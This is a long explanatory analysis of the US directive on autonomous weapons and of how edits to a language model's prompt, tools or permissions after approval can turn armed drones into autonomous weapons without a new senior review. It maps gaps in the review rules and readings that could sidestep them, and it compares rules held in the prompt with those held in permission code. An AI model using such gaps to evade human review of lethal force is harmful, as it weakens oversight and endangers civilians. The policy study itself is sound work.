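# Weapon autonomy reviews when prompts, tools and agent software change after approval

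## What the review rules require and what a scaffold is

The United States' written policy on weapons that can pick out and attack targets by themselves is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, whose latest public version dates from 2023. The directive is an internal order that binds the military departments, combatant commands and defence agencies, and the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Its best-known provision is a senior review, in which three top officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development begins and three must approve them again before operational use.

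In most weapons, the hardware and some purpose-built software determine how much the weapon does on its own. Developers train a general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind Claude and ChatGPT, for many tasks, and its role in any one system depends largely on the instructions, tools and permissions around it. Someone can change these in an afternoon, without touching the hardware, after officials have approved the system. Whether the approval still covers the changed system depends on the wording of the policy and on how such a model is able to take actions.

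The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since an executive order of September 2025, according to the *Defense Primer* (2026), a short guide from the Congressional Research Service. Recent presidential documents therefore address the "Secretary of War", but this is the same office as the Secretary of Defense, and the directive is also the same.

### Autonomous, semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons

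The categories depend on who selects the target, meaning who identifies an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without ...". The Congressional Research Service also points out that the classification does not depend on how advanced the machine is. A decades-old gun with simple radar logic can be autonomous, while a sophisticated missile is not if it flies to a ship the crew chose.

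Operator-supervised weapons are autonomous weapons designed to let an operator stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. They fire without the operator's approval unless the operator intervenes.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The system may find, track and identify possible targets, alert the operator to them, rank the selected targets, time the shot and steer the munition in its last seconds, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage. "Fire and forget" missiles that lock on after launch also count as semi-autonomous. Their crews rely on tactics and procedures to maximize the chance that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on.

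In the directive, a "specific target group" means a particular group, such as one formation of tanks, one flight of aircraft or one flotilla, and does not include a model of tank. An officer who orders a weapon to hit any tank of a certain type in a valley has therefore not selected a target in the directive's sense, and a weapon that can carry out that order by itself is autonomous.

The two main definitions also use different tests. An autonomous weapon is one that *can* select and engage targets on its own, whereas a semi-autonomous weapon is one *intended* to engage only targets an operator has selected. A system that can select and engage targets on its own, but whose owners don't intend to use that ability, arguably fits both definitions. This overlap is small for purpose-built hardware but could be large for software that easily takes on new abilities.

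The 2012 version of the definition referred to "a human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time, and the 2023 version refers only to "an operator". This change matters less than it appears to, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system. An AI model that chooses targets is therefore not an operator, even if its job closely resembles an operator's.

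### The two senior reviews

The first review comes before "formal development". For a major acquisition programme, formal development starts at Milestone B, when the Department of Defense decides to move from early technology work to engineering a product. For other programmes, it starts after the preliminary design review that closes the technology phase. The second review comes before fielding, which the department defines as making a weapon available for operational use rather than for testing, exercises or experiments. This definition applies however the department bought the weapon, so a prototype that a unit takes on operations counts as fielded.

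The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior officer in the armed forces, take part in both reviews. The third official is different in each. Paragraphs 4.1.c and 4.1.d of the directive list what the three must verify each time.

| Matter | Before formal development (4.1.c) | Before fielding (4.1.d) |
|---|---|---|
| Third approving official | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment |
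| Human judgment | The design gives commanders and operators what they need to exercise appropriate levels of judgment over the use of force | Demonstrations have shown that capabilities, interfaces, doctrine and training allow that judgment, and lawful and careful use |
| Limits on an engagement | The system keeps to a time frame, area and other parameters that match the commander's intentions, or else stops or asks the operator | No separate item |
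| People and objects that are not targets | Design and concept of employment account for the risks to them | No separate item |
| Safety and security | The design addresses and minimises the probability and consequences of failures | The protections are in place, along with a regime for monitoring changes in environment, data inputs and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for verification and testing under realistic conditions | Testing assesses performance under realistic conditions and has shown that the system can be reprogrammed fast enough to correct unintended behaviour |
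| Operators | No separate item | Training and doctrine are adequate; the interface is understandable and has clear procedures for switching functions on and off |
| AI capabilities | Plans exist to follow the department's AI ethical principles and its responsible-AI strategy | Deployment and use will follow them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

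Officials judge a design and a set of plans at the first stage, and should have evidence to judge at the second. Two items in the fielding review bear directly on later software changes. One is monitoring, which must detect changes in data inputs and in use that could contribute to a failure. The other is rapid reprogramming. The department has good reason to want engineers to be able to correct a weapon's behaviour quickly, but the same capability makes it easy to alter the weapon in other ways.

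Minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission. A "failure" can come from human error, coding mistakes, jamming, decoys or a situation nobody foresaw. The rules do not require zero risk, and the glossary expressly rules out never engaging as a way to minimise failure.

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon within the directive's scope must pass verification of its hardware and software, realistic developmental and operational testing, and a legal review, whether or not it also needs review by the three senior officials. If the system changes after its initial operational test, it must be tested again. Separate clauses on modified versions of approved weapons determine when a changed system must return to the senior officials.

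The service or agency that owns the weapon is responsible for submitting it for review. The Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, a standing body, can advise on whether a system needs the review, but it does so when a service or agency asks. In practice, much therefore depends on the owner recognising that its weapon is autonomous.

The public record shows what reviewers are supposed to verify but very little about how strictly they do it, and outsiders cannot check individual cases. A Pentagon spokesperson told the trade news outlet DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon. Congress gets more information. According to the Congressional Research Service, the law requires that the defence committees receive a comprehensive report each year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

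### Exempt uses, excluded systems and the waiver

Paragraph 1.2.d of the directive frees four uses from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode of operation in which they are intended to function as autonomous ones;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend installations with personnel, or platforms with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, and that engage only materiel;
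- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that engage materiel to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations;
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel.

The second item covers a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react. "Materiel" means equipment and supplies, not people, so a defensive gun that picked out human attackers by itself would need the senior review even with an operator watching.

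An exempt weapon is still subject to the rest of the directive. Its designers must still provide for human judgment, and its owners must still test it. Department guidance should also require a record of the exemption decision, made before formal development and again before fielding. The exemption depends on how the weapon is intended to be used, and the Department of Defense makes combatant commanders responsible for keeping to that use. They may not use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside the four exempt uses without specific approval.

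Exclusion goes further than exemption, because the directive does not apply to an excluded system at all. Paragraph 1.1.b excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand, mines and unexploded ordnance. It also excludes autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". That last phrase matters a lot for AI software, such as a program that runs on a server at headquarters and recommends targets but does not fire anything. Whether such a program is part of a weapon system depends on where one draws the system's boundary, and the directive only refers to the department's general dictionary of military terms for the meaning of "weapon system".

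Paragraph 4.2 allows the Vice Chairman or any of the three under secretaries to ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". It does not define urgency or set an expiry date for a waiver. The waiver covers only the requirements of Section 4 and paragraph 1.2.c, which set up the senior review, so the testing rules in Section 3 still apply. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 now requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service.

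### Neither a ban nor a human in the loop

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service notes that a number of news reports have wrongly said it does. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision, told reporters on the day of its release that "the directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," according to Breaking Defense.

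The other belief is that the policy requires a "human in the loop". In the usual shorthand, a weapon has a human in the loop when a person selects each target, a human on the loop when a person can watch and stop it, and a human out of the loop when it needs no person to do either. Even officials mix these up. In June 2026, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted an unnamed Defense Department official as saying that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

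The 2023 directive requires that a weapon's design allow the people who command and operate it to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), this means broader involvement in how, when, where and why forces employ the weapon. A person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate autonomously. The department may prefer to keep a person "in the loop", but the directive doesn't use that phrase, and it provides a route to approval for weapons that select and engage targets with no further human input.

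The term "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. According to an August 2018 US government white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, no single level of human judgment suits every context. The right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The policy therefore gives reviewers no fixed amount of human control to check a changed system against. A software edit that removes a person from the choice of targets does not by itself violate the policy, but it may well change which approval the weapon needs.

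### The history of the text and the update of 2026

Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed the first version of the directive on 21 November 2012. The department made a limited amendment in May 2017. By 2022 officials were discussing a revision, as Horowitz confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed the new version, which took effect on 25 January 2023. It set up the working group and tied AI capabilities to the department's 2020 ethical principles. In its announcement, carried in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), the department said the core of the directive was unchanged and attributed the update to advances in technology, reorganisation within the department and a different security environment. According to Breaking Defense, Horowitz called the update "not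 a major policy change".

The next revision was due much sooner. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security. Section 3(a) orders the Secretary of War to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and calls for a review of the directive every year after that. The update must account for the "rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems", respect the chain of command, and fit the memorandum's wider policy, which favours rapid adoption. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time.

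The deadline drew objections within days. In a 12 June letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona and a Marine Corps veteran, argued that a "compressed" timetable raised serious doubts about whether anyone had analysed the risks to American troops. He also warned that adversaries might manipulate "hastily fielded systems" to cause incidents. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), his questions included whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to limiting civilian harm. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June.

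Others thought the speed was unavoidable. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology would be outdated in six months. Horowitz, who had left government by then, was less worried about the revision than Gallego because he trusted the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. In the same article, he explained that the drafters of the 2023 text meant it to adapt to new technology.

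As of 5 December 2026, three months after the deadline, no updated directive had become public, so people outside government had no newer definitions, approvals or modification clauses to compare with those of the 2023 version. A Pentagon memo of 30 November sets dates for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, including operations by October 2027, and the report on it by Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, contains no reference to a reissued directive. This is only weak, indirect evidence that none has been issued, because the memo concerns an organisation and not the review of weapons. The department could also have finished a text without releasing it. By law it must notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, but it need not notify the public, and NSPM-11 separately provides for a classified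 annex. An unannounced replacement is less likely because the 2023 version was published in full, but it remains possible.

### The model and its scaffold

The general-purpose models discussed here are usually large language models. A large language model is essentially a very large mathematical function that takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It cannot look anything up, open a file or send a command by itself, so an ordinary computer program has to do those things for it. The scaffold consists of that program and the prompts, tools, permissions and memory that go with it. The model receives information and acts only through the scaffold.

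The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the program places before everything else the model reads. It usually sets the model's role, its objective and the form of its answers. Tools are functions the program can run for the model, such as searching a database, fetching an image or passing a message to another system. The model reads a short description of each tool and requests one by producing text in an agreed format. Permissions determine which requests the program carries out at once, which it holds for a person to approve and which it refuses. Memory is the record of earlier steps, sometimes with notes from earlier sessions, that the program feeds back to the model.

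These parts work together in a loop:

1. The program assembles the input from the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the memory and the latest data or request.
2. The model returns text, which is either a final answer or a request for a tool.
3. The program checks a tool request against the permissions, then runs the tool, asks a person or refuses.
4. The program adds the result to the input and calls the model again.

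The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or the program reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. The model can respond to the result of each step, which lets a system that produces text pursue a task. If a search finds nothing, for example, the model can try a different one.

Suppose an army brigade uses a model to study video from surveillance drones. The system prompt instructs it to list vehicles that might be hostile and give reasons. Its tools fetch video frames and search a catalogue of vehicle types. The loop may run twenty times before a paragraph appears on an officer's screen. The model is an adviser here, because the officer decides whether to pick a vehicle and gives any order to strike through a separate system.

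Now a programmer adds a tool that sends coordinates to a loitering munition, a drone that circles an area until it receives a target and then dives on it. At first the permissions hold every request until the officer clicks "approve". Later someone edits the permissions so that the tool runs immediately. The model has become an agent that can find a vehicle, send the munition, check the next frame to see whether the vehicle is burning, and send another. The munition and the model's parameters, the numbers its developer set in training, have not changed. An officer selected each target before the tool was added, but nobody does once the tool runs without approval. The stage with the approval click is harder to classify, because approving a target that the model has chosen may be a real decision or a formality.

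As far as is publicly known, the military has used these models only as advisers. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that the department was not publicly known to be using any frontier model (one of the most capable available) in an autonomous weapon system. Anthropic had said the department used its model Claude for purposes including intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. The directive expressly excludes cyber operations, and it probably doesn't cover the other uses either, so long as the software is not part of a weapon system. But a model used as an adviser can still be closely involved in attacks. According to NOTUS, such models help troops identify likely targets, and Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran in 2026.

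Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude in fully autonomous weapons on grounds of reliability. In a statement quoted by the Congressional Research Service, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that such weapons might prove critical to national defence but that frontier systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He was judging the models of early 2026, and models have improved since. Greater reliability would not settle the question of review, however, because even a reliable model can be given a new tool after approval.

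Where a restriction sits in the scaffold also matters. A rule that no strike may go ahead without an officer's consent can be a sentence in the system prompt. The model then has to apply the rule, and may misapply it in a case its author never imagined. If the rule is instead part of the permission code, the program does not run the tool until consent arrives, whatever text the model produces. An operator would notice no difference on a routine day, so a reviewer would have to inspect the code to find out which version the weapon has.

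A configuration is one exact combination of model version, scaffold and settings, and several parties can change it. The developer may replace the model with a newer version, which NSPM-11 addresses in a clause on changes by vendors. A contractor may rewrite the agent program or add a tool, and a unit in the field may edit the prompt to suit a new mission. If the scaffold keeps notes between sessions, its memory also changes through ordinary use, and the model may then behave differently even though nobody has edited anything.

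## How a software change can move a weapon across the review line

A hypothetical example shows which changes matter. An infantry company has twelve small armed drones and one general-purpose model, which runs on a computer in the command vehicle. The contractor delivered them with a complete scaffold, including tools that fetch video, send a drone to a location and release its weapon. Since then, nobody has added a tool or changed the hardware, but changes to just the prompt, the permissions and a few settings have produced six configurations.

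| Configuration | What the model does | Who selects the target | Category | Senior review for an attack mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Summarises sensor data | Operator | At most semi-autonomous | No |
| B | Ranks possible targets for the operator | Operator | Semi-autonomous | No |
| C | Directs drones at each target the operator picks | Operator | Semi-autonomous | No |
| D | Directs drones at one vehicle formation the operator approved | Operator, as a group | Semi-autonomous | No, if the drones keep to that formation |
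| E | Proposes targets and attacks unless the operator vetoes within ten seconds | Model | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
| F | Attacks any vehicle of a given type inside an area | Model | Autonomous | Yes |

### From summaries to a ten-second veto

In A, people fly the drones and fire the weapons, and the model only writes summaries. In B, the model also ranks possible targets. The Department of Defense allows a semi-autonomous weapon to rank targets, so B stays in that category as long as the operator chooses the target. The directive doesn't limit how strongly the ranking may influence that choice. An operator who sees only the model's top three out of forty vehicles has left much of the decision to the model.

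In C the operator picks a target, and the model chooses the drone, the route and the moment of attack. A semi-autonomous weapon may do all of this. Something close to C already exists. In 2026 TechSpot reported that, in a closed military test in California, software from the startup Scout AI turned a single command into a drone strike. A model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission and delegated parts of it to models about a tenth that size, which ran on a ground vehicle and on the drones. Scout AI says in its release that the software submits its plan to the commander for approval before acting. The system resembles C if that plan identifies the target, but it is closer to F if the plan only describes what the drones should look for, even though a commander approved it.

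D is semi-autonomous because one particular formation counts as a specific target group, but this becomes harder to apply when the vehicles move. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for single tanks, they have to work out which ones belonged to the original group, which arguably breaks the link to the human decision.

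In the company's scaffold, a setting could control how closely a vehicle must match the original sighting and how far from it the drones may search. With a strict setting, the drones attack only the approved vehicles, while with a loose one they attack any similar vehicle nearby, which is effectively F. The directive does not specify where between these settings D ends.

The change from C to E clearly crosses the line. In C, no drone attacks unless the operator acts, whereas in E a drone attacks if the operator does nothing for ten seconds. The edit may change only one value in the permission file, but the model now selects the target, and the glossary's definition of an autonomous weapon expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. A change from D to F crosses the same line when someone edits the prompt to replace "the nine vehicles in this formation" with "any vehicle of this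 type in this valley".

The veto in E may also give the operator too little chance to intervene for the drones to count as operator-supervised. If all twelve drones propose a target at once, the operator has less than a second to review each one. If the drones don't count as operator-supervised, E would be an ordinary autonomous weapon and would not qualify for the two exemptions that require operator supervision.

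Under those exemptions, E does not need the senior review if the drones protect a staffed base against a massed drone attack and engage only equipment. In 2012 the Department of Defense limited this kind of exemption to defending manned installations and platforms. The 2023 version of its directive added the defence of unmanned vehicles and vessels. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, noted in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the added exemption does not require the weapon to be intercepting a time-critical or saturation attack.

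In Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons*, the policy researcher Zachary Kallenborn argued that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could be construed as defending the drone. On that reading, the infantry company could send E after enemy vehicles and call it self-protection. This would be a strained reading for drones whose purpose is to attack, but the directive has no definition of "defending" that rules it out.

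F needs the senior review, but officials may well approve it. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes a similar case, a future combat drone allowed to attack enemy bombers during a war. The drone's updated autonomy software would have to pass the Pentagon's testing first, and the commander who authorised the mission would exercise the human judgment and be accountable for the result. The order in F would also need a time limit, because Scharre reads the 2023 text as ruling out autonomous weapons without limits in time and geography.

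All these classifications treat the drones and the model as one weapon system. According to CSIS, people still tend to picture the drone or the munition as the weapon, although the definition depends on function. On its own, a drone from configuration F fits neither main category. It isn't autonomous, because the model in the command vehicle selects the targets, and it isn't semi-autonomous, because no operator selected them. The definitions give a sensible answer only if the weapon system includes the model.

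### When nobody has reviewed the weapon before

The rule for a changed weapon depends on the weapon's history. Suppose the company received its drones in configuration C, which made them semi-autonomous, so the senior officials never reviewed them. A year later, someone switches them to configuration E for attack missions.

Paragraph 1.2.c(1) requires the senior review for autonomous weapons "that are modifications of an existing non-autonomous weapon system", and paragraph 4.1.b repeats the requirement, except where the new use is exempt. Neither paragraph sets a minimum size for the modification, so even a one-line edit can require the review if it makes the weapon autonomous. Kahn (2023) points out in *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* that the requirement applies even if the underlying system has been in use for years.

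But the directive does not define "modification", so soldiers who type a new instruction might say they are using the weapon, not modifying it. Paragraph 2.12.c closes most of this gap for combatant commanders, because their duty to keep weapons within the exempt uses covers employing a weapon as well as modifying it. Paragraph 2.12.a also requires them to use each weapon consistently with its approval as autonomous or semi-autonomous. A commander whose troops move from C to F on an attack mission without approval has broken the policy whether the change counts as use or modification.

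These duties help only if the commander knows about the edit. A contractor's engineer could change the permissions during maintenance. The directive applies only to organisations within the Department of Defense, so the department would have to control that engineer through the contract.

The two-stage procedure is also poorly suited to prompt edits. Paragraph 4.1 requires both reviews for a weapon that the department develops and then fields, but a prompt edit has no Milestone B or preliminary design review to mark the start of formal development. On a literal reading, a programmer who can turn C into F in an afternoon needs one approval before starting and another before the company may use the result. Officials could reasonably go straight to the fielding review when nothing is left to develop, but the directive does not provide for this.

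### When the officials have already approved the weapon

The rule is looser for a weapon with an existing approval. Suppose the senior officials approved F for attacks on one type of tank in open desert. Under paragraphs 1.2.c(2) and 4.1.a, a modified version of F needs a new review if its system algorithms, intended missions, intended operational environments, intended targets or expected adversary countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved weapon. The difference must also cause the weapon "to fall outside the scope of what was previously approved". Scharre called this clause, which was new in 2023, "a particularly consequential addition", partly because it gives guidance on which modifications require a new review.

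Several edits to F clearly involve one of the five. Replacing the tank with a truck changes the targets, moving the search area into a town changes the environment, and adding an order to escort a convoy changes the mission. A new model version probably changes the algorithms.

Countermeasures are different because the enemy can change them. If the enemy starts using inflatable decoys and nobody modifies the drones, there is no modified version, so the clause doesn't apply, even though the testers may never have considered decoys. Section 3.d requires the weapon's owner to monitor for changes in the operational environment that call for more testing, but it does not require a new approval.

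The baseline for comparison is the weapon officials approved, not the previous version, so twenty small edits can add up to a substantial difference even if each looked trivial. This protects against gradual drift, but only if someone has recorded the approved configuration.

The directive does not define "system algorithms", and it is unclear whether a prompt is one. A prompt can contain the rules for deciding what is a target. In an older weapon, a programmer would have written those rules in code, and they would plainly have been part of an algorithm. The case against counting a prompt as an algorithm is that it is an input, like the coordinates crews load into a missile before every launch, and nobody thinks loading coordinates changes the missile's algorithms. But coordinates only give the missile a destination and do not include rules for deciding what is a target.

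Whether a prompt counts as an algorithm often makes no difference. A prompt that names a new type of target changes the intended targets either way. The dispute matters for edits that change how the model reaches its decisions but leave the missions, places and targets alone. For example, someone might add the sentence "if identification is uncertain, assume that a vehicle moving towards friendly troops is hostile". The drones would still be hunting the same tanks in the same desert, but they would probably attack more vehicles that were not tanks. If a prompt is not an algorithm, nothing in the clause seems to cover this edit.

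The wider reading seems better. Before formal development, the senior officials must consider the weapon's "target selection and engagement logic" as part of its design and concept of employment, and in F much of that logic is in the prompt. It would be odd to review the logic once and then treat later edits to it as data. The drawback is that every order typed to the model would count as changing an algorithm. Only the word "substantially" would exempt routine orders from senior review, and the directive gives no measure of what is substantial.

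### How broadly the first approval describes the weapon

Even a substantial change needs no new review if it stays within the scope of the earlier approval, so much depends on how officials first described the weapon. If they approved "attacks on enemy armoured vehicles in desert terrain", the company could switch the target to another type of tank, rewrite most of the prompt and perhaps replace the model without leaving that scope. If they approved only one model version with one prompt against one type of tank, almost any edit would fall outside the scope.

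The directive does not specify how detailed an approval must be. A service that wants freedom to make changes has a reason to ask for a broad approval, which the officials have a reason to resist. They must verify before fielding that the weapon has been tested under realistic conditions, and a broader approval should need a wider range of tests.

Outsiders cannot see how this works in practice because there is no public example of an approval whose scope could be compared with a later change. According to Breaking Defense, a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. By January 2023 officials were declining to tell campaigners whether any had.

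The directive's flow chart is slightly inconsistent with its text. Under the chart, a weapon can proceed if it "is not substantially different from what was previously approved", with no separate check of the approval's scope. A substantial change within a broad approval therefore passes under the text but seems to fail under the chart. The text should prevail because the chart is only an aid, but a busy programme office may well work from the chart.

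### What the drones can do and what their owner intends

The drones in C already have what they need to carry out F, since the model can recognise vehicles and the scaffold contains a tool that releases weapons. They fall into the overlap between the two definitions because they *can* select targets by themselves but their owner *intends* them to attack only what the operator picks.

Gubrud (2015) criticised the 2012 version of the directive for much the same reason. Gubrud argued that a semi-autonomous weapon may have every technical ability of an autonomous one except target selection. If it needs only a person to say "Go", someone can readily modify it to work without that signal. Just Security gives the example of defence company Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly perform the whole mission by themselves. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make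 the final decision to attack, so design and operating procedures keep a weapon that could work like E closer to C.

A test based only on capability would also have a problem, because many very old weapons would count as autonomous if independent action after launch were enough. In an exchange with Gubrud, Scharre and Horowitz gave the example of the Wren, a German torpedo from the Second World War that homed in on the noise of a ship's propeller. Gubrud replied that the worry is about future weapons, not old torpedoes. That is fair, but a definition in a working policy has to cover both.

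The words "once activated" in the definition of an autonomous weapon partly solve the problem. If the permission code in C blocks every weapon release until the operator picks a target, the activated system cannot select and engage targets by itself. If only an instruction in the prompt tells the model to wait, the system can select and engage targets by itself, and it is semi-autonomous only because its owner intends it to follow that instruction. The directive does not draw this distinction, but its wording supports it. On this reading, two versions of C could belong to different categories.

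A weapon may also have an autonomous mode that nobody currently uses. Paragraph 1.2.c includes weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes in the senior review, and the exemption for purely semi-autonomous weapons does not cover them. Scharre takes this to mean that any weapon with an autonomous mode needs review, although defensive systems may still be exempt on other grounds. If the contractor had written the prompt for F and put it in a menu, the drones would have such a mode even if the company never opened the menu. Here too the flow chart is more lenient, because it exempts any weapon "only intended to be used as" a semi-autonomous one. An owner could therefore avoid the review by promising to leave the mode switched off.

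With a general-purpose model, an operator can create a new mode by typing an instruction, without anyone building it in advance. If every instruction the model could follow counted as a mode, almost any armed drone with a capable model and a weapon-release tool would need the senior review. If only prepared prompts counted, the drones could go from C to F without ever having an autonomous mode for officials to review. The modification clause would apply when the operator typed the instruction, but the only safeguard at that point would be the operator's knowledge of the rule.

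### From F to C and back again

Changes can also reduce autonomy. Suppose the senior officials approve F and the company uses it, but after a near miss with a civilian lorry the commander orders a return to C. The drones are semi-autonomous again, and the return to C doesn't need a new senior review.

Three months later the company wants to return to F. Paragraph 4.1 requires no review if a previous approval covers the weapon. The old approval should be enough if the company restores the same model version, prompt and permissions for the same missions and targets. But in the meantime the contractor may have replaced the model, or the scaffold may have filled its memory with notes from operations in C. The restored configuration would still be labeled F but would not be the one the officials approved. Someone would have to compare the two and decide whether they differ substantially.

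The officials could also have approved C and F together, along with the procedure for switching between them. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that defends ships, has worked in a similar way for decades. Horowitz explains that a person normally controls it directly but can activate an automatic mode when there are too many incoming threats to handle. Although the gun is exempt from the senior review because it is defensive, the comparison is useful because changing modes is ordinary use and not a modification. The same would be true of the drones if the approval covered both modes.

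The answer is different if the officials never approved F. Horowitz stresses that the directive does not regulate experiments, so the company could try F on a test range and go back to C for operations, but it could not use F in an attack without the senior review. Even leaving the F prompt on the drones might be a problem, because fielding includes making a weapon available for operational use, and a prompt that an operator can load in seconds is arguably available.

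### Retesting and rapid reprogramming

Section 3.c sets separate rules for retesting a changed weapon. The tests must be "appropriate" and must ensure that critical safety features still work. The directive does not list those features, so it is unclear whether the operator's choice of target in C is one of them. Scharre notes that the 2012 directive gave specific guidance on testing software, while the 2023 version lets the department choose its methods.

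Testers must also identify any new operating states. An operating state is a variable or set of variables that reflects the system's status. The drones might have four: searching, target listed by the model, target selected by the operator, and attacking. A state transition matrix records which states can lead directly to which others. The entry from "target listed" to "attacking" is zero in C, because a drone must first pass through "target selected", but becomes one in E. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a senior Pentagon official, can order extra tests for each new or revised state, and a change to the matrix may require a new operational test of the whole system.

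These rules work well for changes in permissions but less well for changes in prompts. The move from D to F might not change the matrix. In both configurations, a drone searches, finds a vehicle that matches its instructions and attacks. Only the description of the vehicle changes, but that takes the weapon across the review line. The definition of a state is broad enough for testers to treat each prompt as a new one, but the number of states would then have no practical limit.

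A change can also require retesting but not a new approval. If the contractor installs a new model in C, testers must check it, but the weapon remains semi-autonomous and the senior officials have no role. Passing the tests doesn't replace an approval, so the drones could perform flawlessly in F and still lack permission to be there.

The directive also requires testing to confirm that a weapon's "autonomy algorithms can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", and before fielding, senior officials must verify that engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly enough. Editing a prompt is one of the quickest corrections. Suppose the drones in F start to mistake farm tractors for military vehicles. An operator can add "never attack tractors" to the prompt in a minute. The new instruction narrows the set of targets, so it probably stays within the scope of the approval, but somebody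 must still test it.

A weapon can be both quick to reprogram and subject to testing, so the two demands are compatible. But the directive sets no deadline for the tests and has no faster route for corrections, and the waiver for urgent military need does not cover the tests. Until the testers finish, the company can either ground its drones or keep flying them with a known fault.

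## Two views on whether the present definition is enough

Officials can sensibly categorize the infantry company's drones only if they treat the drones and the model in the command vehicle as one weapon system. Commentators disagree about whether the directive's present wording leads officials to do that. Noah Tan, writing in Just Security in July 2026, argued that the definitions need updating but not an overhaul. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023, has also defended its basic approach. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS argue that the central definition has to change, because people apply it to drones and missiles and overlook the software that directs them.

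### The case for keeping the definition

The present definition is based on what a weapon system can do, regardless of where the computer is. If a model in a vehicle picks targets and drones attack them, the combination meets the definition. The model cannot count as the drones' operator, and Scharre remarked beside the glossary entry for "operator" that there was "no need to worry about bots controlling bots".

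The American military has also long used weapons whose parts are in different places. Scharre's examples of weapon systems with several levels of autonomy are Aegis, the combat system on Navy ships, and Patriot, the Army's air and missile defence system. Both link radars, computers and launchers, and in their automatic modes the computers choose which incoming missiles to shoot down. All of these are treated as parts of the weapon, along with the interceptor. A model that directs drones could likewise count as part of a weapon system.

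The one-sentence definition has also remained usable as weapons technology has changed greatly. Tan points out that Israel's Harpy drone, which could find and destroy enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s, arguably meets it. So does Russia's V2U, a loitering munition from 2025, if reports that it uses AI to pick its own targets are accurate.

Changing the definition could complicate diplomacy. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade without agreeing on how to define them. Tan expects these talks to get harder if governments lack definitions they can agree on internally. The core of the American definition has stayed the same since 2012, which at least gives other countries something stable to respond to.

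In a 2026 interview with Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz also said that separate Pentagon guidance on the use of force, not the directive, keeps people responsible for attacks. Lawyers wrote that guidance to reflect the law of war, and it determines whether a person makes a real decision. Commanders must follow it whether they use a bow and arrow or an autonomous drone. Software outside the directive would therefore still be subject to the law. But the guidance governs the decision to attack and doesn't replace the directive's requirements for testing and approval.

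### What Tan and Horowitz would change

Tan asks for two clarifications, one of which concerns specific target groups. Tan reads the directive's examples as suggesting that "any armored vehicle" is too broad a group, but wants the Pentagon to expand the definition to deal with harder cases, such as the tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive.

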